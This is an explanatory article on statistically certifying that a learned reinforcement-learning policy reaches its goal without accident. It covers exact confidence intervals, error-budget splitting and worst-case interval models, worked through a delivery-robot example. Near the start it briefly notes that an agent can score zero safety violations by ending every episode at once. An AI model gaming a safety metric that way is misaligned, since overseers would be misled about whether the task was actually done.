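# Certifying that a learned policy reaches its goal safely, from sampled trajectories

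## What does a safety certificate for a learned policy claim?

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what a system observes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, and the policy is usually a neural network rather than a rule written by hand. A safety certificate for such a policy is a statistical statement that, with a given confidence, the policy reaches its goal without an accident in at least a given share of its runs. One way to obtain a certificate is to run the policy many times, count how often each situation leads to each of the others, put exact confidence bounds on the underlying probabilities, and compute the worst result that the bounds allow.

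A delivery robot might have to cross a yard, then a corridor, then a lobby. At each stage it either moves on or collides with something, and moving on from the lobby means that it has delivered its parcel. The stage is the robot's state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model for decisions with uncertain outcomes, consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and these probabilities. It has the Markov property, which means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

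The quantity to certify is the reach-avoid probability. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, define it for a goal set G, an unsafe set U and a horizon of h steps. With sₖ for the state after k steps, and the policy held fixed, it is

p = Pr( for some k ≤ h: sₖ ∈ G, and sⱼ ∉ U for every j ≤ k ).

For the robot, G is "delivered", U is "collided" and h is 3. If the chance of a collision were 0.001 in the yard, 0.002 in the corridor and 0.001 in the lobby, then p would be 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.999, or about 0.996. A run that never arrives also counts as a failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for acceptance tests of policies bought from outside vendors, counts an episode as a failure if it misses the goal or exceeds its safety budget, because an agent can achieve zero safety violations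 by ending every episode at once. What happens after a safe arrival does not affect p.

### Why sample the policy at all?

An engineer can seldom work out p on paper when the policy is a neural network, though it would be possible for a ten-line program in a simple yard. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews attempts to verify such policies. Deciding whether a network ever selects a forbidden action for some input in a given region is NP-hard, and exact methods take exponential time in the size of the network in the worst case. Even a complete answer would cover only one decision. A policy influences which states it meets later, so errors accumulate, and a policy that is robust at every step may still cause an accident over a long run. To analyze how the policy and its surroundings interact over a whole run, the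 analyst also needs a model of the surroundings.

There is also a commercial obstacle, because vendors often protect their work by delivering a policy as a sealed program or a remote service that accepts an observation and returns an action. GS and colleagues have in mind telephone operators who run equipment from several vendors and must judge policies for antenna tilt or transmission power as black boxes. Sampling is still possible, since it requires only that the system can be executed (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*). However, samples can bound how often failures occur but can never prove that there are none.

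The idea combines two lines of work that go back about thirty years, statistical model checking and interval models. Statistical model checking grew out of a 2002 proposal by Younes and Simmons to check probabilistic properties of a system by simulating it and testing hypotheses on the outcomes. Their method needed a system that the tester could start from any state. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, dropped this requirement and worked from a fixed set of recorded traces, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. Legay and Delahaye report that Younes later showed this solution to be incorrect and offered another. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trace interval models to interval Markov chains in formal verification and, in artificial intelligence, to *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision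 Processes* by Givan, Leach and Dean (1997). Such a model is now called an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite model that gives only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Control engineers later combined sampling with these models. Badings, Abate and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based robust control of autonomous systems with non-Gaussian noise*, sampled disturbances such as wind gusts on a drone, turned the samples into intervals and computed a controller for the resulting IMDP. Nazeri and colleagues replaced those intervals with the tighter Clopper–Pearson bounds, which date from 1934, and *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) uses the same bounds. All this control work searches for a good policy, whereas certifying a policy that somebody else has trained requires only the checking step.

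### Two probabilities, one inside the other

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, apply that part to systems in which a neural network estimates the state from images. Their guarantee has two levels. Write D for the recorded data and τ for a future run. Then

Pr over D [ Pr over τ ( τ succeeds ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

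The inner probability, p, is the share of future runs that reach the goal safely. The outer probability is over the draw of the data. The value of β is computed from the data, so it varies between data sets, while p is a fixed property of the robot in its surroundings. The certificate is therefore the output of a procedure, and 1 − α is that procedure's success rate.

Suppose a hundred laboratories each test the same robot, whose true p is 0.996, and each computes its own lower bound with α = 0.05. On average, at least 95 of them will get a bound no higher than 0.996. The others, five or fewer on average, will have had lucky data and certified a bound above the true p. No laboratory can tell from its own data which group it is in. On this frequentist reading, the 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the share of deliveries that will succeed or the probability that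 this robot is safe. Finding that last probability requires a prior belief about p, which the data then update. Peper and colleagues use the frequentist reading for the certificate and take the Bayesian approach only later, to check whether a new environment still fits the model built in the old one. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also uses the frequentist reading, and its guarantee holds with a given probability "over the random training dataset".

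The inner number, 1 − β, is a lower bound on the success probability p, so a robot certified at 0.99 may fail only once in ten thousand runs. The bound applies to a single run. At a success rate of exactly 0.99, a hundred independent deliveries have about a 63% chance of including at least one failure. The probability p is also an average over whatever varies between runs. If one delivery in a hundred starts from an awkward loading bay and always ends in a crash, p can still be 0.99.

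*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "reach-avoid probability certificate" for any function that lies at or below the exact probability under a fixed policy. This definition has only the inner level. The outer level enters when the bound is computed from samples, and a stricter α then yields a larger β from the same data. GS and colleagues therefore separate the confidence level, which governs statistical error, from the reliability threshold, which is the highest failure probability a buyer will accept. The buyer has to choose this threshold, since no statistical method can determine it. In their procedure, a policy passes if the upper bound on its failure probability does not exceed the threshold.

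### What the tester counts

A tester can count transitions in a set of trajectories in two ways, which lead to certificates of different scope. The first is to ignore the actions and record only how often the robot went from each state to each next state. *ProbGuard* (2025), a runtime monitor for language-model agents, keeps counts of this sort. The resulting rows (a row is the set of probabilities of all next states from one starting point) describe the policy and its environment together. The second is to record how often each action in each state led to each next state, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). These rows describe how the environment responds to an action, regardless of how the action was chosen.

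A formula in Suilen and colleagues connects them. For a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and that has no memory of earlier states,

Pπ(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Fixing the policy settles every choice, and what remains is a Markov chain, a model with chance but no decisions. This matters for any method that relies on simulation, since Legay and Delahaye warn that such methods cannot deal with systems in which some choices remain open. (If the policy does remember, the states of the chain are whole histories, and there are infinitely many of them.)

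Suppose the robot brakes at a blind corner in the corridor on 90% of its runs. The chance of a collision is 0.001 if it brakes and 0.011 if it doesn't, so the corridor's collision probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.002, the figure used above. If the vendor ships an update that brakes only half the time, the corridor's collision probability rises to 0.006, and p falls from about 0.996 to 0.992. A tester who counted only the moves from stage to stage has to start again, because those counts depend on the old policy. If the tester also recorded the actions, they can keep the environment's two rows (the outcome probabilities with and without braking) and put in the new braking frequency.

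Data from an old policy can be reused for a new one only if the old policy took the new policy's favoured actions often enough to give useful counts. The tester must also know how often the new policy takes each action, or else assume the worst choice. The states must be detailed enough that the environment's response does not depend on how the policy reached them. Recording actions also spreads the same data over more rows, which widens each interval. Plain state-to-state counts are therefore often better for a sealed policy that will not change.

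### A thousand runs without a collision

Now suppose the true probabilities are unknown, and all of the robot's 1,000 runs have ended in a delivery. This record doesn't show that the robot is perfectly safe. If runs are independent, a robot that collides on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision. The chance is about 14% for a robot that collides once in 500 runs, and still about 2% for the robot with p = 0.996. The record makes high collision rates implausible but doesn't rule out low ones, so a certificate has to specify the boundary between them. Any such boundary depends on four premises: valid intervals, independent samples, adequate states and unchanged conditions.

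Each transition probability has an interval, and the computation for the whole run assumes the worst values within those intervals, so its result is reliable only if the true values are inside them too. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) requires all the intervals to contain their true values simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α. It is not enough for each interval to meet that probability separately. The tester also cannot remove collisions from the model just because none occurred. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a count of zero cannot by itself prove a transition absent, even after a great many trials. Each of the robot's three stages therefore keeps a collision interval with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero.

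The samples have to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none influences another. GS and colleagues ensure this for whole episodes by resetting the simulator each time, with a newly sampled initial state and new noise. Ensuring it takes more care with a physical robot. A thousand runs on one quiet Sunday share any conditions peculiar to that day, so they provide less information than a thousand independent runs would. The robot's record also contains 3,000 transitions, three from each run, and it is not obvious whether these may count as separate samples.

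Adequate states are harder to guarantee. Someone chose an abstraction that maps everything true of the robot to one of three labels (yard, corridor or lobby). If a knock in the yard bends a wheel, the risk in the corridor depends on what happened earlier, so the Markov property fails. The model also has no state for a robot that gets stuck. Dividing the states more finely helps with some of these problems but adds more rows to estimate. For a toy car that must climb a hill, Peper and colleagues divided position into intervals of 0.05 and velocity into intervals of 0.005.

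Finally, the policy must be used under the same conditions in which it was tested. Peper and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the environment that produced the data and loses its meaning elsewhere until someone has reconciled the two environments. They can differ in context, which means any condition outside the model's states that changes behaviour, such as the site, the lighting or signs that a test is under way. The allowance α covers only an unlucky draw of data, assuming all four premises hold, so it does not account for a change in conditions. A tester can ensure valid intervals by arithmetic and independence largely by the design of the test, and the trajectories give some evidence about the states. The premise that conditions stay the same concerns future runs, so more runs of the same test do not support it.

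## How do counted transitions become exact probability bounds?

The arithmetic behind valid intervals starts from a single transition, such as the robot's move from the corridor to a collision. The tester has counted n visits to the corridor and k collisions there. If the visits are independent and the tester fixed n in advance, each visit is like the toss of a coin that comes up "collision" with an unknown probability p. The count then follows the binomial distribution,

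Pr(exactly k collisions) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k visits out of n. (In recorded trajectories the number of visits to a state is itself random, which this formula does not allow for.)

The frequency k/n is the natural estimate of p, but it leaves no margin for luck. Clopper and Pearson found a margin by testing every candidate value of p against the data. Write F(k; p) for the probability of k or fewer collisions, which falls as p rises. The tester rejects a candidate if F(k; p) is below α, because so few collisions would then be a surprise. The upper bound U is the largest candidate that survives, so it solves

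F(k; U) = α.

Suppose there were 2 collisions in 1,000 visits, and α is 0.05. The test does not reject a collision rate of 0.004, because a robot with that rate has about a 24% chance of 2 or fewer collisions. It rejects 0.010, because the chance is only 0.3%. The upper bound is 0.0063, the rate at which this chance equals α. The lower bound L is 0.00036, the rate at which the chance of 2 or more collisions equals α. A tester who wants both bounds at once uses α/2 for each.

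The upper bound is too low in at most a fraction α of data sets. To prove this, let p now be the true value. The bound U falls below p exactly when the observed count k satisfies F(k; p) < α. The counts that satisfy this inequality run from 0 to some largest count k*, so the probability of observing one of them is F(k*; p), which is below α. If no count satisfies it, the bound is never too low. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for every n and every p.

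Software finds U and L as quantiles of the beta distribution, and the reason is a small trick. Draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number of draws that are at most p has the same binomial distribution as the collisions. At least k + 1 draws are at most p exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest draw is at most p, and that draw has the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k). So 1 − F(k; p) equals the probability that a Beta(k + 1, n − k) variable is at most p, and

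U = the (1 − α)-quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k),
L = the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1),

with L = 0 if k = 0 and U = 1 if k = n. Bayesian statisticians also use beta distributions to describe beliefs about p, but no prior belief enters here.

For a clean record the equation has a solution by hand. With k = 0, F(0; p) is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

U = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α) / n.

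A thousand visits without a collision therefore give an upper bound of 0.0030 at 95% confidence. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the bound for n visits without a collision is about 3/n at this confidence.

### What "exact" means

The coverage of an interval method is the probability, over the draw of the data, that the interval contains the true p. Clopper–Pearson bounds are called exact because their coverage is at least 1 − α for every p. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) also calls them "conservatively valid", which is more accurate. The coverage usually exceeds 1 − α because counts are whole numbers, so the error probability can only change in jumps. With 1,000 visits and a nominal confidence of 95%, if the true p is 0.004, the upper bound is too low only when there are no collisions, so the coverage is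 98.2%. If p is 0.002, the bound is above p even with no collisions, so the coverage is 100%. The coverage falls to about 95% when p is just above a value the upper bound can take, such as 0.0030 for no collisions or 0.0047 for one.

The Wald interval, which appears in most introductory textbooks, does worse. It is k/n plus or minus z·√(k/n · (1 − k/n) / n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and it relies on the bell-shaped curve that binomial counts approach when n is large. With zero collisions, its width is zero, which would mean that collisions are impossible. If the true collision rate is 0.001, there is a 37% chance of observing no collisions, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 63% of data sets.

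Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval uses the same curve but computes the spread from each candidate p instead of from the observed frequency. Its width no longer collapses to zero, but when the true probability is near 0 or 1, the interval can still contain it less often than claimed. The worst case is a rare transition that happens to occur once. After one occurrence in 1,000 visits, the lower end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 0.00018, against 0.000025 for Clopper–Pearson. If the true probability is slightly below 0.00018, 16% of data sets contain at least one occurrence, and the Wilson interval excludes the true probability in all of them. This matters for a certificate when the rare transition is a good one, such as a recovery from a skid, because a lower bound that is too high makes the robot look safer than it is.

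*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods of this kind reach the nominal coverage only on average over all values of p. A tester has one robot with one p, so average coverage is of little use to them. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* rejects the Wilson interval for a related reason. The paper's guarantee combines many intervals and is valid only if each of them is valid.

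Wilson's interval with a continuity correction, which allows for whole-number counts, has insufficient coverage at high confidence levels and for p near 0 or 1, exactly the conditions in which a certificate is used. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), a comparison of intervals for statistical model checking, states as a theorem that the corrected interval reaches the nominal coverage for every p. Budde and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, later list it as unsound because of the insufficient coverage. Suppose the tester allows each bound an error probability of 3 in a million. After one occurrence in 1,000 visits, the corrected Wilson lower bound is about 0.000012. If the true probability is just below that, the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 visits, and so of a wrong bound, is slightly more than 1%, several thousand times the error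 allowed.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem but pays for it in width. It gives

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ),

and it holds for averages of any bounded quantity, so it takes no advantage of the small spread of a binomial count near 0. For the clean record of 1,000 visits it yields 0.0387, which is thirteen times the exact bound. The gap widens with more data, because the Hoeffding margin shrinks with the square root of n and the zero-failure bound with n itself. To bring the Hoeffding bound down to 0.0030, the tester would need about 167,000 clean visits.

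Upper bounds on the collision probability after 1,000 visits, one-sided, nominal confidence 95%:

| Collisions | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 0.0387 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 | 0.0397 |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0.0060 | 0.0063 | 0.0407 |
| 5 | 0.0087 | 0.0102 | 0.0105 | 0.0437 |

Wilson's upper bounds are close to the exact ones, but the small difference is enough to leave them short of their stated coverage. When p is just above 0.0027, a clean record occurs with probability 6.7%, and the Wilson bound then falls below p.

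Budde and colleagues name two alternatives to Clopper–Pearson intervals, the Blyth–Still–Casella and Wang intervals, that are also sound and, in a specific sense, shorter. Both are hard to program and take a great deal of computation.

### Choices to make before the data come in

The coverage proof assumes that the rule for computing the bound does not depend on the data. One way to break this assumption is to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided bound after seeing the results. *Interval POMDP Shielding* and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* always use two-sided intervals, with α/2 for each end, even when the count is zero and the lower bound is trivially 0. For the clean record, this gives an upper bound of 0.0037, instead of the 0.0030 from a one-sided bound. A tester who needs only an upper bound on the collision probability can use all of α for it, but must decide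 this beforehand. If the tester plans a two-sided interval and switches to the one-sided bound on seeing a clean record, the error probability can rise to about 6%.

The rule for when to stop sampling can also invalidate a bound. A tester who discards the record after each collision and starts again will eventually collect 1,000 collision-free visits from any robot that does not collide every time. Budde and colleagues show that recomputing the Clopper–Pearson interval after each sample, and stopping once it is narrow enough, also gives less than the nominal coverage, because the interval's width depends on the observed frequency. Two sound alternatives are to compute the sample size in advance for the widest case, a frequency of one half, or to use part of α for a rough first interval and plan the remaining sampling from it.

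A subtler mistake comes from conformal prediction, which uses past data to construct a set of outcomes that should contain the next one. When the outcome is "safe" or "unsafe", the set is either {safe} or {safe, unsafe}. Several 2024 papers on the safety of learned controllers took the guarantee for such sets as a bound on the failure probability. Coppola and Mazo show that it is not one, because it only covers how often the set contains the outcome. If the true failure probability is above the tolerated level, the predictor still meets the guarantee by returning {safe, unsafe} often enough, since that set always contains the outcome.

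The confidence level in the conformal theorem comes from the same binomial tail F(k; p) as the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, so a tester who sets the theorem's cut-off to the observed number of failures gets that bound. But the theorem requires the tester to choose the cut-off before seeing the data, so it doesn't justify the bound in this case. A safety case should rely on Clopper and Pearson's argument, which does justify it.

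### Dividing α among the intervals

The worst-case computation for a whole run needs all its intervals to be right at the same time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, however the errors depend on each other. With m intervals, the tester allows each an error probability of α/m, which keeps the chance of any error to at most α. The shares can be unequal, as long as they add up to α and the tester sets them in advance.

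Each of the robot's three rows needs only one upper bound, on the probability of a collision. With α = 0.05, each gets 0.0167, and 1,000 clean visits now give

1 − (0.05/3)^(1/1000) = 0.0041

instead of 0.0030. A model with 40 states and 10 actions has 40 × 40 × 10 = 16,000 conceivable transitions. If each needs its own bound, the allowance falls to about 3 in a million, yet the zero-failure bound only rises to 0.0126. Sixteen thousand times as many bounds have made each one about four times as wide.

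The approximation for a clean record shows why:

U ≈ ln(m/α) / n = ( ln(1/α) + ln m ) / n.

The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of intervals, m, so each doubling of m adds ln 2 / n, which is 0.0007 for 1,000 visits. The dependence is logarithmic because every further clean visit multiplies the probability of a clean record by 1 − p, so a fixed number of extra visits makes an error ten times less likely, however unlikely it already is. The number of visits has a much larger effect. If each of the 16,000 bounds rested on 25 visits, the bound would be 0.40, and even a single bound using all of α would be 0.11. For a tester who divides the states more finely, the visits per row therefore matter much more than the division of α.

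The union bound is slightly wasteful. If the samples from different rows are independent, the tester can instead require the product of the rows' success probabilities to be 1 − α, which allows each of three rows an error probability of 0.01695 instead of 0.01667. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that this saved about 1% of the samples on a set of standard models.

### Rows with several successors

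Suppose the robot can also get stuck in the corridor. A visit now has three possible outcomes, or successors, so the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which generalizes the binomial to more than two outcomes. For each successor, the usual method counts how many visits ended there rather than elsewhere. This count is binomial, so the method can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from it, using that successor's share of α. The three intervals have dependent errors because they use the same visits, but the union bound holds even when errors are dependent.

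The set of admissible rows then consists of all probability distributions whose entries lie within their intervals. Requiring the entries to add up to 1 rules out some combinations without lowering the confidence level. *Interval POMDP Shielding* gives an example in which one of two outcomes has an interval from 0.65 to 0.95 and the other from 0.10 to 0.30. Since the two must add up to 1, the first can only lie between 0.70 and 0.90. With two successors, a single interval is enough, because p is within its bounds exactly when 1 − p is within the bounds obtained by subtracting p's bounds from 1. With three or more, deriving the last interval from the others makes it wider, because their margins add up.

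The alternative is to put one region around the whole row. Write p̂ for the list of observed frequencies and p for the true row. The L1 distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences over all successors. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that, with probability at least 1 − α, a row with r successors satisfies

‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≤ √( 2 · ( ln(2ʳ − 2) + ln(1/α) ) / n ).

The admissible rows form an L1 ball of this radius around the observed frequencies. For two successors the inequality reduces to the two-sided Hoeffding bound, as Meggendorfer and colleagues show, so it has the same weakness near 0. For a row with ten successors, 1,000 visits and no collisions, the L1 ball has a radius of 0.141. It allows a collision probability of up to 0.070, half the radius, because any probability added to the collision is also taken from other successors and so counts twice in the distance.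 Ten two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals with the same total α allow only 0.0060.

The ball gives tighter bounds than separate intervals when both the probability and the danger are spread evenly across the successors. Suppose each of 100 successors is seen in 10 of 1,000 visits, and half of the successors lead to trouble. The separate intervals allow about 0.38 of the probability to move from the harmless half to the troublesome half, while the ball allows only 0.19. Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer separate intervals in general, partly because the ball's radius grows with the number of successors. A better reason to use them for a certificate is that the transitions that matter are usually a few rare accidents, and binomial intervals bound rare events more tightly than the ball does.

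### Transitions that never occurred

Like collisions, other transitions remain possible even when their count is zero. In most models, unseen transitions far outnumber the ones that occurred. In 1,000 runs, for example, the robot never jumped from the yard straight to the lobby and never drove back from the lobby to the yard. The tester can handle such transitions in three ways, which require different amounts of outside knowledge.

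The easiest way to tighten the bounds is to know which successors are possible. If the building's layout rules out a jump from yard to lobby, the tester deletes that transition, and it takes no share of α. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this the grey-box setting, in which the tester knows the graph of the model but not its probabilities. The tester has to learn the graph from how the system is built.

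A weaker assumption is that every possible transition has probability at least p_min. The tester adds up the lower bounds of the observed successors. *Robust Shielding* explains that if the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so there is no other successor, up to the error already allowed for. (Meggendorfer and colleagues print the threshold as p_min instead of 1 − p_min, which must be a slip, because a single successor seen in half of all visits would then rule out all others.) If p_min is 0.001 and the robot always moves from the yard to the corridor, the tester needs 2,995 visits before the lower bound for that move passes 0.999 at 95% confidence.

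After that, the rule would declare a collision in the yard impossible, but this conclusion depends on the assumed p_min. The smallest probability may be visible in the code of a communication protocol that flips simulated coins, but it can't be read off a physical robot. The robot's collision probability could be one in a million, and a tester who assumes a p_min of 0.001 would be excluding that possibility by assumption.

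The third way needs no such knowledge. The tester divides α among upper bounds for every conceivable successor, including those with a count of zero, which is how the number of bounds reaches figures like 16,000. Dividing α this finely widens each bound only modestly, because the width depends on α through a logarithm. However, the worst case can now send a little probability from every state to the most dangerous state in the model. A tester can reduce this effect by merging all unsafe states into one before collecting data, so that they share a single bound. The robot's model already does this, since "collided" covers every kind of collision.

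*Robust Shielding* tested the first two ways on three simulated tasks, a media streaming controller and two grid games. It built shields, which are filters that block an agent's unsafe actions, from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action, at 95% overall confidence. Shields built from intervals met the required safety level both with a known graph and with a known p_min. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, and with an unknown graph, the method also needed a minimum number of samples before it could start. Shields that treated the plain frequencies k/n as the true probabilities often fell below the required level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the tests are a limited check of the safety figures, but the failures of the plain frequencies fit the theory.

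### How many samples does a better interval save?

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured their improvements against the usual practice in statistical model checking, which was to divide α equally among all transitions and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. They report savings of "up to two orders of magnitude" in samples in their abstract. Most of the improvements behind this figure do not involve Clopper–Pearson.

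In one experiment they asked how many samples it takes to learn every transition probability to a given precision. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper–Pearson, and changing nothing else, reduced the number by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.44. This is much smaller than the factor of 167 for the robot's clean record because the sample size must cover the worst case. They prove that all three intervals they recommend or compare (Hoeffding, corrected Wilson and Clopper–Pearson) are widest when the observed frequency is one half, where Hoeffding's inequality is nearly as good as the exact bound. The gain also shrinks as the model grows, from 1.44 with 52 transitions to 1.20 with about 299,000, because each transition gets a smaller share of α.

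The larger reductions in sample count came from using less of α. If only one of two successors needs an interval, the tester needs 5% fewer samples on average. Where a state can be entered in only one way, the tester can estimate two consecutive steps as one, which cut the number of samples by up to half. Other reductions depend on what the tester wants to know. From some states the goal is certain or out of reach whatever the exact probabilities are, so their transitions need no intervals. In groups of states where every state can reach every other, all states have the same chance of eventually reaching the goal, and only the transitions out of the group matter. This relies on unlimited time, so it does not carry over directly to a reach-avoid probability with a limit of h steps.

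In a second experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues combined all their improvements and tested them on nine pairs of a model and a question. For each pair, they simulated a fixed number of runs and computed the baseline's interval for the probability of reaching the goal. They then looked for the smallest part of the same data from which their own method gave an interval at least as narrow. The factor of two orders of magnitude comes from one pair, a network protocol with a deadline, where their method needed only 455 runs to match the baseline's interval from 61,140, a ratio of 134. For the other eight pairs, the ratio was between 2 and 79.

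In three of the nine cases, the interval to be matched was more than 0.5 wide, which is too wide to certify anything. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the better interval from that of the techniques that save α. On real data the better interval may contribute more than 1.44, because most observed frequencies are far from one half. The researchers give this as part of the explanation for one model, a wireless network whose rows often have 16 equally likely successors.

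They recommended either the corrected Wilson interval or Clopper–Pearson, which is narrower for frequencies near 0 or 1. Given the later doubts about the corrected Wilson interval, Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice for a certificate. They also proved that the intervals earlier control work derived using the scenario approach always contain the Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data.

The clearest case of adoption is MODES, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset, in which Budde and colleagues implemented their own recommendations, based on this comparison. The teams partly overlap, and the adoption covers only the choice of interval. MODES estimates the probability of success directly from whole runs and does not learn individual transitions, so the methods for saving α among transitions do not apply. *Robust Shielding* and *Interval POMDP Shielding*, both from 2026, learn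 separate probabilities for each state. They also use Clopper–Pearson, and they divide α using the plain union bound.

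## How do the bounds become one guarantee for the whole run?

Each interval bounds the probability of a single transition. To certify a run of many steps, the worst-case computation finds the lowest success probability among all models whose transition probabilities lie within the intervals.

### The interval model and the adversary

An IMDP has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀ and a finite set of actions A, like any MDP. In place of each transition probability P(s, a, s′) it has a lower bound ℓ(s, a, s′) and an upper bound u(s, a, s′). The admissible rows for state s and action a are the probability distributions μ that respect these bounds:

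𝒫(s, a) = { μ : Σ μ(s′) = 1, and ℓ(s, a, s′) ≤ μ(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every s′ }.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also requires the lower bounds in each row to add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, since otherwise no probability distribution would fit. Clopper–Pearson intervals always meet this condition, because the observed frequencies lie inside them and add up to 1. If the tester never saw action a in state s, every successor gets the interval from 0 to 1.

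The adversary is an imagined opponent who wants the run to fail, used only to describe a minimum over models. Whenever the policy takes action a in state s, the adversary picks a row from 𝒫(s, a), and the next state is drawn at random from that row. Once the policy's and the adversary's choices are fixed, the run is an ordinary Markov chain with a single success probability.

The adversary's choice at one state places no limit on its choice at another. Researchers call such a model rectangular. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, also let the choice depend on the time step, so the adversary may pick a new row each time the run returns to the same state. If the real probabilities are constant, the adversary has more freedom than the robot's surroundings do, which can only lower the result. But this freedom also splits the minimum over all models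 into smaller minimums, one for each state and step.

### Working backwards from the end of the run

Suppose first that the tester counted only moves from state to state, so that each state s has one set of admissible rows, 𝒫(s). Write Vₖ(s) for the worst-case probability that a run from s reaches the goal set G within k steps without entering the unsafe set U, where G and U do not overlap. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 in G and 0 everywhere else. For every k, Vₖ stays at 1 in G and at 0 in U. For all other states,

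Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over μ in 𝒫(s) of Σ μ(s′) · Vₖ(s′).

This computation is robust value iteration, and after h rounds it gives V_h(s₀), the worst case for the whole run. The index k counts down the steps remaining. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) expresses this countdown as a step counter added to the state, which is also the way to model a policy that behaves differently as a deadline approaches.

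If the tester recorded the actions, the adversary minimizes separately for each action, and the recursion averages the results, weighted by the policy's action frequencies π(a | s). If the tester doesn't know these frequencies, the recursion takes the lowest result over all actions instead. That bound holds for any policy, even one with memory, but it may be very low. Control engineers looking for a good policy take the highest result over all actions.

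A single minimum is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a state has three possible successors, with these values and intervals:

| Successor | Value Vₖ | Interval | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | [0.85, 0.93] | 0.87 |
| B | 0.90 | [0.05, 0.12] | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | [0, 0.01] | 0.01 |

The adversary first gives each successor its lower bound, which uses up 0.90 of the probability. It then hands out the remaining 0.10, starting with the worst successor. C can take only 0.01 before it reaches its upper bound. B takes another 0.07, which brings it to 0.12, and the last 0.02 has to go to A. The value of the state is

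0.87 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9693.

No other admissible row gives a lower result. In any other row, some successor's probability is below its upper bound while a better successor's is above its lower bound, so moving probability from the better one to the worse one would lower the result. If the row didn't have to add up to 1, the adversary could keep A at 0.85, and the result would be 0.9495.

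### Why the result is a lower bound

Let Wₖ(s) be the true probability of reaching G from s within k steps without entering U, so the robot's reach-avoid probability p is W_h(s₀). The claim is that Vₖ(s) ≤ Wₖ(s) for every state s and every k if every true row lies within its intervals.

The proof is by induction on k. With no steps left, V₀ and W₀ are equal. In G and U they remain equal for every k. Now suppose the claim holds for k, and let P(s, ·) be the true row of some other state s. Then

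Vₖ₊₁(s) ≤ Σ P(s, s′) · Vₖ(s′) ≤ Σ P(s, s′) · Wₖ(s′) = Wₖ₊₁(s).

The first inequality holds because the adversary minimizes over a set of rows that includes the true one. The second follows from the claim for k, and the final equality follows from the Markov property, since what happens after the next step depends only on s′.

The statistics enter only through the condition that every true row lies within its intervals. The tester divided α so that this condition fails in at most a fraction α of data sets. In all the others, p is at least V_h(s₀), and therefore

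Pr over D [ p ≥ V_h(s₀) ] ≥ 1 − α,

which is the certificate, with 1 − β = V_h(s₀). Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, prove the corresponding result for a wider range of objectives by the same union bound.

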